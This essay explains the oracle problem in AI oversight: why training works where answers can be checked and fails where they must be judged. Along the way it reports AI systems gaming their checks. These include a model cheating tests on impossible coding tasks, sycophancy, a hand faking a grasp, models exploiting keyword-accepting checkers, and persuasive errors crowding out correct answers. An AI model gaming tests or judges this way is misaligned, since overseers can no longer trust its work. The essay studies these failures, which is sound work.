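# The oracle problem in scalable oversight: why supervision works where answers can be checked and fails where they must be judged

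## What an oracle is and why oversight needs one

The oracle problem, a term from software testing, is the difficulty of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones without anything reliable to check them against. It matters to AI because developers train models by rewarding good outputs, so they need a way to decide which outputs are good. An *oracle* is whatever they use to decide: an answer key, a proof checker, a test, a measured outcome, or a judge whom people have reason to trust.

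Suppose someone asks a language model to do two things. The first is to prove a lemma in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean in which mathematicians write every step of a proof in a formal language. A checker goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the proof, and its verdict holds even if the person who asked could never have followed the argument. The second task is to read the reports of forty experiments on a newly trained model and say whether they show that the model is safe.

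The model will also answer the safety question, but no program can check whether the answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers cannot test an advanced model by putting it where it could do serious harm. They instead measure *proxies* for the quality they care about, such as results from honesty tests or probes of the model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how much those results show about how the advanced model will behave in use. The safety question asks for this same kind of judgement, so the answer can only be checked by more judgement.

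### The oracle in software testing

Testing a program means running it on an input and comparing its output with the output it should have produced. William Howden called the source of that expected output a "test oracle" in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. In 1981 he described it as an external mechanism for checking test output, which could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or even informal descriptions of the design.

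Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, deals with programs that have no oracle. People write some programs to find an answer they don't already have. Patel and Hierons note in a mapping study of the literature that researchers use "non-testable systems" and "oracle problem" interchangeably. Davis and Weyuker proposed a partial remedy, the *pseudo-oracle*, which is a second program for the same job, written by a different team or in a different programming language. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may share a mistake even when they agree.

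Weyuker also observed that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong whatever the input was.

Barr and colleagues give the notion an exact form. A test oracle *D* is a function that takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a system and what the tester observed, and returns true or false. It is a partial function, which means that for some records it returns nothing at all. Next to it they define the ground truth *G*, which returns the right answer for every record and which nobody possesses except in trivial cases. Two properties relate them:

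- *D* is sound if everything it accepts is in fact correct: *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*.
- *D* is complete if it accepts everything that is correct: *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*.

In general, no test oracle is both sound, accepting only correct answers, and complete, accepting all of them. A working proof checker is sound with respect to the formal statement, but it will reject a good argument that skips a step. A test suite with the right expected values tends to have the opposite problem, passing every correct program but also some incorrect ones that fail only on inputs nobody tried.

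The survey also covers oracles that return a verdict only with some probability. If the chance of the right verdict exceeds 50% by a fixed margin, the tester can reach any level of confidence by consulting the oracle repeatedly on the same case. The margin must exist for that particular case, so repetition doesn't help if a judge makes the same mistake on it every time.

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concern oracles that come from a formal specification, 245 concern oracles that testers derive from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, and 76 concern faults so obvious that they need no specification, such as a crash. Only 56 deal with what to do when no automatic oracle exists, which is the situation in the safety question above. The final source of information is then a human, who may know unwritten expectations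 and norms.

### Two other senses of the word

In computability and complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that an abstract computer can query with any instance of some problem, receiving the answer in a single step. The box is correct by definition, even on problems that no program can solve, whereas a tester's oracle costs money and makes mistakes. Research on AI oversight also uses the theorists' sense, because several proposals borrow from complexity theory. For instance, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) models black-box functions as oracles and considers proof systems whose guarantees hold for any oracle.

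Writers on AI risk also use "oracle AI" for a system that only answers questions and takes no actions of its own. People consult such a system as the oracle, whereas in the oracle problem the AI's answer must itself be checked.

### How a training signal reaches a model

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, which turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Training changes the parameters in small steps, guided by a signal. The simplest signal is a label, which is an answer to a question written by a person or another model. Training raises the probability of that answer even if it is wrong.

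Comparing answers is usually easier than writing them, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) exploits this. Labellers see two answers to the same request, A and B, and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score *r*. A common assumption is that

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by two points is preferred about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labellers' recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The formula includes the labeller's choice between A and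 B but has no term for whether either answer is correct.

A model can learn, without any malice, to produce behavior that looks right to people but is far from what they wanted. An article by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a system that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but learned to hover a simulated hand in front of it, which looked like grasping. The article also describes sycophancy, where a language model learns to agree with its users because people have trouble telling whether an answer is correct or just agrees with them.

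When answers can be checked automatically, developers can replace the reward model with a program that assigns the reward. The program might compare a mathematics answer with an answer key, run a test suite on code, or check a proof. The model attempts each problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. People still choose the problems and write the checks, but the reward doesn't depend on a labeller who may be tired.

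In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI at hard tasks, Jan Leike (2024) calls this kind of evaluation outcome-based, because it involves running the code and seeing what happens. He says it is no use for judging whether a long series of actions by an AI agent harms a person. The outcome would answer the question, but nobody wants to find out by letting the harm happen.

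### What scalable oversight means

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate on tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and co-authors and describes the aim as reliable supervision of systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it similarly but compares system and evaluator only on the skills the task requires.

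The boundaries of scalable oversight are vague. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* covers only supervision during training, while *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a user deciding whether to accept a single answer from a finished model. BlueDot Impact includes both and says the field has no clear consensus on what belongs.

Leike's version is the most useful here because it centres on the missing oracle. He treats oversight as yes-or-no classification (is this statement true? is this response the better one?) without access to the *ground truth*, the correct answer. He says the ground truth exists, but the supervisor usually has to work with proxies. Developers can often pay people for good enough answers now, but he expects that to stop working as the tasks get harder.

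The lack of a ground truth also makes it hard to test whether an oversight method works. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* calls for real-world test tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate directly but have a ground truth to score against. Such tasks are scarce because real-world tasks generally lack a ground truth.

### The argument in five premises

Together, these points make an argument that a weak supervisor can train a stronger system where an oracle exists and will fail where there is none. Bowkis and colleagues make most of this argument for one field, alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. The general version is as follows.

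1. Training reproduces what the supervisor rewards, mistakes included.
2. On *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria of success, a cheap check exposes the supervisor's mistakes.
3. On *fuzzy* tasks, which lack such criteria, and where human judgement is also flawed in a consistent direction, the mistakes are systematic and nothing exposes them.
4. When AI systems help with the evaluation, the result still rests on some *base judgement* that no further step checks.
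5. AI-assisted evaluation therefore moves the problem to the base judgement, unless that judgement is easier than the original one and people make it more reliably.

Researchers have used experiments to contest the claim that training reproduces the supervisor's mistakes (premise 1). BlueDot Impact describes one in which a small GPT-2-class model labels true-or-false questions, often wrongly, and a far larger model trains on those labels. The larger model performs much better than its teacher, probably because it could already answer such questions and the poor labels were enough to bring out that ability. But Leike reports that in reward modelling, the task closest to what RLHF needs, students barely outperformed their teachers.

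Testers themselves have doubts about the easy check (premise 2). Michael Bolton, a software tester writing on DevelopSense in 2015, holds that all oracles are fallible and that no number of passing tests proves a program correct. For example, a calculator may return 4 for 2 + 2 but display it in white on a white background. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* also treats oracles as heuristics that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. The lemma has a similar weakness, because the checker certifies the formal statement, but a person still has to read it and decide whether it is the lemma they meant. Models can also try to pass the check without doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. So a crisp task lets the supervisor check part of what they want,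 and the size of that part varies by task.

The disagreement over premise 3 is mostly about how much work it covers. CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, argues that fuzzy tasks give no precise training signal because people differ on what counts as a correct response. The argument needs a stronger claim, since an imprecise signal may still be right on average. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), accepts that conceptual research is hard to evaluate, but thinks AI systems doing empirical research could put a great deal of work into testing and improving evaluation methods. Some recent evidence on empirical research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports on AI systems working as researchers on ten specific failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The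 paper warns that these measures are proxies and that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

Premise 4, that a base judgement exists, is the least disputed. Even in Constitutional AI, where a model gives feedback in place of human labellers, people write the guidelines the model applies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes the base judgement in its mathematics. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and whoever applies the method must supply limits on both rates.

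The real disagreement is over the "unless" in premise 5. Leike expects evaluation to be easier than generation, and each layer of AI assistance to make the next evaluation easier. Bowkis and colleagues agree that breaking a task into parts helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but call it an open question whether that condition holds in alignment research. For example, one part might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether a new model is covertly pursuing a goal of its own, and experts could well disagree about that.

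It is also unclear how capable the judge has to be. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model's reaction to another's answers separates right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, models of equal size from different families did as well as a much stronger verifier, and the size of the capability gap made no detectable difference (correlation +0.12, p = 0.71). Stronger verifiers did help on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall a fact without options to choose from (+0.63, p = 0.03). Grade-school mathematics showed no clear trend. Scoring the verifiers required answer keys, which all three benchmarks have.

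## Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and tasks that are hard to supervise

Most work has no answer key, but people can still judge much of it well. A reader can tell whether a summary matches a short article, and a child can tell a dog from a cat. A missing key is a problem for oversight only when the judges who replace it make mistakes. Researchers sort tasks into *crisp* and *fuzzy*, but this distinction only partly identifies the tasks where judges make mistakes.

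Bowkis and colleagues take the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" from a 2024 post by Leike and treat them as the ends of a spectrum. A task is crisp if someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as in proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment. A task is fuzzy if it is hard to specify what makes an output good and reasonable experts may disagree, as in identifying objects in images or deciding what a research paper implies. In his 2024 talk, Leike says that the tasks he wants to supervise are ambiguous and may not have one correct answer, such as deciding which of two responses is less offensive.

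The definition of a fuzzy task combines two conditions, but a task can meet one without the other. For example, it is hard to write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but people hardly ever disagree about whether they are looking at one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore divide fuzzy tasks further. They count spotting a bus as easy to supervise, and they call a task *hard to supervise* if human judgement of its output is systematically flawed. In AI safety assessments, they worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise.

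### Clear criteria and reliable judges

How clearly someone can state what counts as success is one matter, and how reliably people recognise success is another. All four combinations occur.

| | People judge the output reliably | People misjudge the output in consistent ways |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear criteria** | Is this short sum right? | Does this long proof contain a gap? |
| **Unclear criteria** | Is there a bus in this picture? | What do these experiments imply about a new model's safety? |

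Bowkis and colleagues use "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks, but people also misjudge tasks with clear criteria. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of a puzzle that asks for the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get it wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

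A few seconds of arithmetic would expose that mistake, but an expert can need days to find one in an AI-written proof. Mathematicians quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describe models that overstate the published results they cite or bury the crucial error in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who works on First Proof, which sets research problems for AI systems, says the first round taught the team how difficult it can be to check the results. Once someone pointed out a gap in a proof, though, every mathematician would agree that the proof had failed.

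Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee reliability either. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show that experts across a whole field can misjudge the evidence. They add that physicists recovered because they could test their hypotheses and try again, and that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

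Some writers use "fuzzy" for both kinds of difficulty. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether someone has reached a known goal. The post points out that people who build benchmarks leave out tasks they can't easily grade, so benchmark scores mostly reflect performance on tasks that are easy to check. It also reports an impression, based on anecdotes, that models do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. High benchmark scores may therefore overstate how well models do on tasks that are hard to check.

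### Three ways to lack an answer key

Sometimes an answer key is possible but takes too much expert time to produce in full. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, so experts can't review every proof that a model writes in training, but they can review a sample. Leike describes a version of this called sandwiching, in which developers pay people with more expertise than their ordinary labellers for better labels, then use those labels to measure how well an oversight method works. He expects sandwiching to stop working once developers can no longer find people who know enough to give better labels.

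Other answers exist but can't be observed safely, or can't be observed yet. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to collect. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but the patients may die. Petri-dish experiments are safe, but the results may not carry over to people. Griffin says the trade-off is more gradual in business, where a developer could train an AI system to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, and then a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries greater financial and legal risk. He says alignment research may have no such gradual steps.

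The question "does this drug kill patients?" is clear even when there is no safe way to find the answer. Griffin therefore stretches the meaning of "fuzzy" in suggesting that a lack of safe outcomes to learn from may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. A forecast of who will govern a country in twenty years also has clear criteria, but the answer will arrive far too late to train a model that people want to use this year. Developers can test a forecasting method on past events, though they then have to judge whether the future resembles the past closely enough.

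Some questions, such as Leike's about which response is less offensive, may have no answer apart from people's considered judgement. The best available answer is probably what people would say after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. A quick verdict can still be wrong by that standard, for instance because the labeller doesn't know that a phrase is a slur in another country. But Leike's view that a ground truth exists holds for offensiveness only after someone has decided whose considered judgement counts and how much reflection is enough.

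A supervisor can pay for a review of a proof or wait to see whether a forecast comes true, but spending more money or time on judging whether something is offensive only produces more careful opinions.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

Without an answer key, a supervisor depends on someone's judgement, and psychologists have studied when that is wise. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition misleads people, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition served them well. They set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, people can develop skilled intuition only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

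Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses couldn't explain how. The researchers identified the cues, including some not yet in the medical literature, by questioning the nurses about particular cases. A later team built a course for new nurses around these cues. The diagnosis had been fuzzy in the sense that nobody could state the criteria, and it became less fuzzy when someone wrote them down.

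Long-range political forecasting does not meet the conditions. Philip Tetlock followed experienced, highly educated experts and found that they forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, because history is too complex for anyone to learn reliable cues. Expertise can also be uneven within one profession. For example, auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

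Feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients in his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

Judges also cannot tell how good they are from how confident they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about each new case. He and Klein recommend ignoring a judge's confidence and looking at how regular the environment is and what the judge has had a chance to learn.

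For AI oversight, this means asking how the judge acquired the skill. The nurses could soon find out whether a baby was infected. A labeller who picks the better of two chatbot answers may never find out which one was right, and can do this for years without improving. Judges reliable enough to replace an answer key have often learned by seeing the outcomes of cases they had judged.

Skill at spotting mistakes can also become less useful when the material changes. Mathematicians learn what mistakes look like by reading proofs by students and colleagues, who usually understand the advanced terms they use correctly. Abouzaid says in Scientific American that AI systems make mistakes that no human who knew what the words meant would make. If so, readers can infer less from fluent terminology in an AI-written proof than in a human one, and they have to learn new cues.

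### Formal proofs and intended meaning

Even a machine-checked proof, which seems to be the purest example of a crisp task, requires a person to compare the formal statement with the original one. Language models increasingly translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements, a task called autoformalization, and they can get the meaning wrong in ways the proof checker cannot detect.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. It gives three plausible Lean versions of the theorem, only one of which is faithful. One of the unfaithful versions is still provable, so a successful proof doesn't show that the translation is faithful. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the statements from a leading autoformalization system differed in meaning from the original in at least one way.

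*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example of such a slip. Suppose a sentence states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, where r is the least natural number with a certain property, and takes for granted that such a number exists. A translator might define r with Lean's function for the least element of a set, which returns 0 if the set is empty. The equation holds for 0 as it does for any other number, so Lean accepts the proof even though nobody has shown that any number has the property.

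*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) addresses this danger by instructing its model not to weaken a hypothesis or choose a definition that makes the claim trivially true. If the faithful statement is too hard to prove, the model must leave the proof open with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The prompt tells the model that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." Someone still has to read the result to check whether the model complied.

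Requiring a translation to compile can make it less faithful. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that checks students' proofs step by step. Experts who compared the students' steps with the system's handling of them judged it unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, roughly ten times the rate. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean could not compile the step as written, so the system revised the translation until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake. It did this even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning where the student was wrong. An overall error rate of about 3% would hide how much more often the system fails on incorrect steps, which are the ones a checker is meant to catch.

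Automatic tools can find some bad formal statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses one kind of program to look for statements that are true only because their conditions can never hold, and another to look for counterexamples. According to the paper, though, finding many defects still requires understanding what the statement means. The paper also cites the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, where engineers had to revise the formal specification many times to make it match the behaviour they intended.

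Formal proof still saves the supervisor a lot of work, because the checker verifies the proof and the supervisor reads only the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading a long proof. How much is left to judge depends on the specification, which may be one line for a theorem in analysis and much longer for an operating system.

### Audits of test suites and answer keys

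People also write the test suites and answer keys that make other tasks crisp, and several audits in 2026 found them wrong surprisingly often.

SWE-bench is a set of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem's description and the code from before the fix, and must write new code that passes tests it never sees. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems because some of the tests were unfair, and in 2024 it released 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 of these problems, and 59.4% still had serious defects in the tests or the description.

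That percentage covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct answers will naturally be more common in such a group. About 82 problems were defective, or 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem in the code-checking tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a programmer who fixes the problem but picks another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. In one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one issue and the tests cover three. A further 5.1% had other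 defects.

Faults like these also mean that a model can pass by remembering details that the problem description leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

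OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, working five to a task, counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

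Some tests rejected correct solutions, as before, but others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers named this leniency as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed a fair number of broken ones, either because the tests were too lenient or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

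*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit in which one person covered the whole set and estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two figures may be closer than they look.

Benchmarks can contain many faulty problems even in mathematics, where a numerical answer is either right or wrong. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. The model submits a short program that outputs its answer, which is graded automatically. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review the number of faulty problems was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records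 that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). Among the 50 hardest problems the count was 19.

Most of the corrected problems presumably had a definite answer all along. The criteria were clear and the grading was mechanical, but people had made mistakes in the problems or their answer keys, so the grader could mark a right answer wrong.

### Does crispness belong to the task or to the check?

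Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy can depend on how the work is checked. When mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs, they counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Some proofs fell close to this threshold, which Scientific American calls "somewhat murky", and the final scores were partly a toss-up. If someone wrote the same proofs in Lean, software would either accept or reject each one.

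A task can be crisp even without an answer key. Epoch AI also runs a benchmark of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection that were unsolved when the benchmark began. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, and Epoch links to Lean proofs for some of its own solutions. Lean can check whether a proof is correct even if no person had solved the problem before.

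This suggests that crispness is mainly a property of the check, but the task limits which checks anyone can build. A program can count the insults in two responses and rate the one with fewer as less offensive. The result is clear, but it doesn't measure offensiveness, since a polite sentence can be deeply offensive. Griffin gives the example of writing a good document on company culture. The document is hard to judge by itself, but a company might measure it by its effect on profit. Profit depends on many other things, so the company would still have to judge how much the document contributed.

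Tasks that look crisp as a whole often contain such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues mention automated red teaming, in which an AI agent searches for ways to make another model misbehave. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. A test can confirm that the agent's code runs, but not that the agent looked for the right behaviours.

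## Random error, systematic error and training against a judge

A supervisor who makes many mistakes can still train a good model if the mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose a labeller answers a thousand yes-or-no questions and gets a random 40% of them wrong. The true rule matches about 600 of the labels, and no other simple rule matches more, because nothing about a question predicts whether its label is wrong. A model that can't memorise every label therefore does best by learning the true rule, and becomes more accurate than the labeller. This may partly explain why strong models sometimes outperform the weak models that label their training data.

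Now suppose the labeller gets every question with a double negative wrong, and such questions make up 40% of the total. The error rate is the same as before, but a wrong rule (read a double negative as a single one) fits all thousand labels. The model learns that rule, and training on another ten thousand labels only reinforces it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in automatic checkers. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else in the question or answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to write the keyword, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

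### How many votes a panel is worth

The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to ask several and take the majority answer. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time with 3 judges, 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which also implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is wrong more often than right. On a kind of question where each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

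Judges who share training, sources or habits tend to make the same mistakes, and a simple formula shows how much this costs. Score each judge 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and let σ² be the variance of that score. The average over *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The panel is then as steady as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

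*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 100 judges and ρ = 0.2, this gives 100/20.8, or about 4.8 effective votes. A thousand judges would give 4.98, and the total stays below 1/ρ, which is 5, however many judges are added.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted for only 2.18 independent votes. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors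 were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and took a third of the items from those that people disagreed on most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel also counted for only about two votes when the task was to choose the better of two responses.

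The product-labelling project *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges and found that they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members. Combining many pieces of evidence about a model's safety can likewise add less than their number suggests if the pieces are correlated.

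### A worked illustration of selection

Correlated errors limit what a panel can do with a fixed set of answers. Training adds another difficulty because it changes the answers. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A model's answers to a set of questions start out 30% right, 69% plainly wrong and 1% persuasively wrong. A judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and 99% of the persuasively wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies each type's share by the judge's acceptance rate for that type, then divides by the total so that the shares sum to 100%. In the first round, the products are 0.30 × 0.90, 0.69 × 0.05 and 0.01 × 0.99.

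A second judge also accepts 90% of right answers but errs at random on wrong ones, accepting 6.3% of them whether or not they are persuasive. Before training, both judges give the correct verdict on 92.6% of answers.

| Round | Right | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Answers the judge accepts | Right, if the judge errs at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 31.4% | 30.0% |
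| 1 | 85.9% | 11.0% | 3.1% | 81.0% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 95.7% | under 0.1% | 4.2% | 90.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 92.0% | – | 8.0% | 90.7% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 81.7% | – | 18.3% | 91.6% | over 99.9% |
| 36 | 49.3% | – | 50.7% | 94.6% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 9.0% | – | 91.0% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

Three rounds of training against the flawed judge remove nearly all the plainly wrong answers and raise the share of right ones from 30% to almost 96%. After that, almost every answer is either right or persuasively wrong, and the ratio of persuasive errors to right answers grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 each round. The ratio starts at 1 to 30, and 1.1^36 is about 30.9, so persuasive errors overtake right answers at round 36. The judge's approval rate rises throughout. By round 60 its verdict is correct on only 9% of answers, although the judge has not changed.

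An exact checker, which accepts all right answers and no wrong ones, leaves only right answers after one round. Random error only slows this down. A judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones still raises the share of right answers to 96% after ten rounds.

A flawed test suite can produce the same figures as the flawed judge. Suppose the answers are programs, and 1% of them handle the inputs in the tests but fail on others. If the suite passes 99% of these and rejects 10% of correct programs because it requires a detail the description never mentions, the table applies unchanged. If the suite passes all of these and all correct programs, the ratio of the two stays at 1 to 30 and the share of correct programs settles at 96.8%. This does little harm when correct programs are common, but on a hard problem where only 0.1% of first attempts are correct and 1% merely fit the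 tests, the share of correct programs settles at 9%.

Training reinforces ways of working as well as individual answers. Even a judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones may approve a bad way of working more often than a good one. If the judge approves careful work on 30% of hard problems and a confident bluff on 50%, bluffing will spread, even if the judge prefers every right answer to every bluff.

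The illustration is much simpler than real training, in which a model writes new answers as it changes. The model can start to produce persuasive errors that were absent at the start, or it may never produce the errors that would persuade the judge. Real training may also stop long before round 36.

### Planting errors in an exact checker

Egashira and colleagues tested these effects on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained two language models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, and planted different errors in the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and kept learning.

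Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a faultless checker. It levelled off at 64.3% with a checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". In the "python" case, besides inserting the word, the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output, so it got worse at the arithmetic. Accuracy could collapse even if the checker made very few mistakes at the start. A keyword that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model gained too little from using it.

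The survey concludes that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. For random errors, the strength of the training signal depends on

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

Theory predicts that a model learns more slowly as *J* shrinks, learns nothing when *J* is 0 and gets worse when *J* is negative. One experiment reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes *J* 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. When the rewards were reversed on 50% of questions, which makes *J* 0, the model learned nothing.

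That result may overstate how well training tolerates noisy rewards. A related Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark when its rewards were entirely random, possibly because it had already seen many of the problems. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, although *J* was then 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. According to the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, so nobody knows how widely the tolerance holds.

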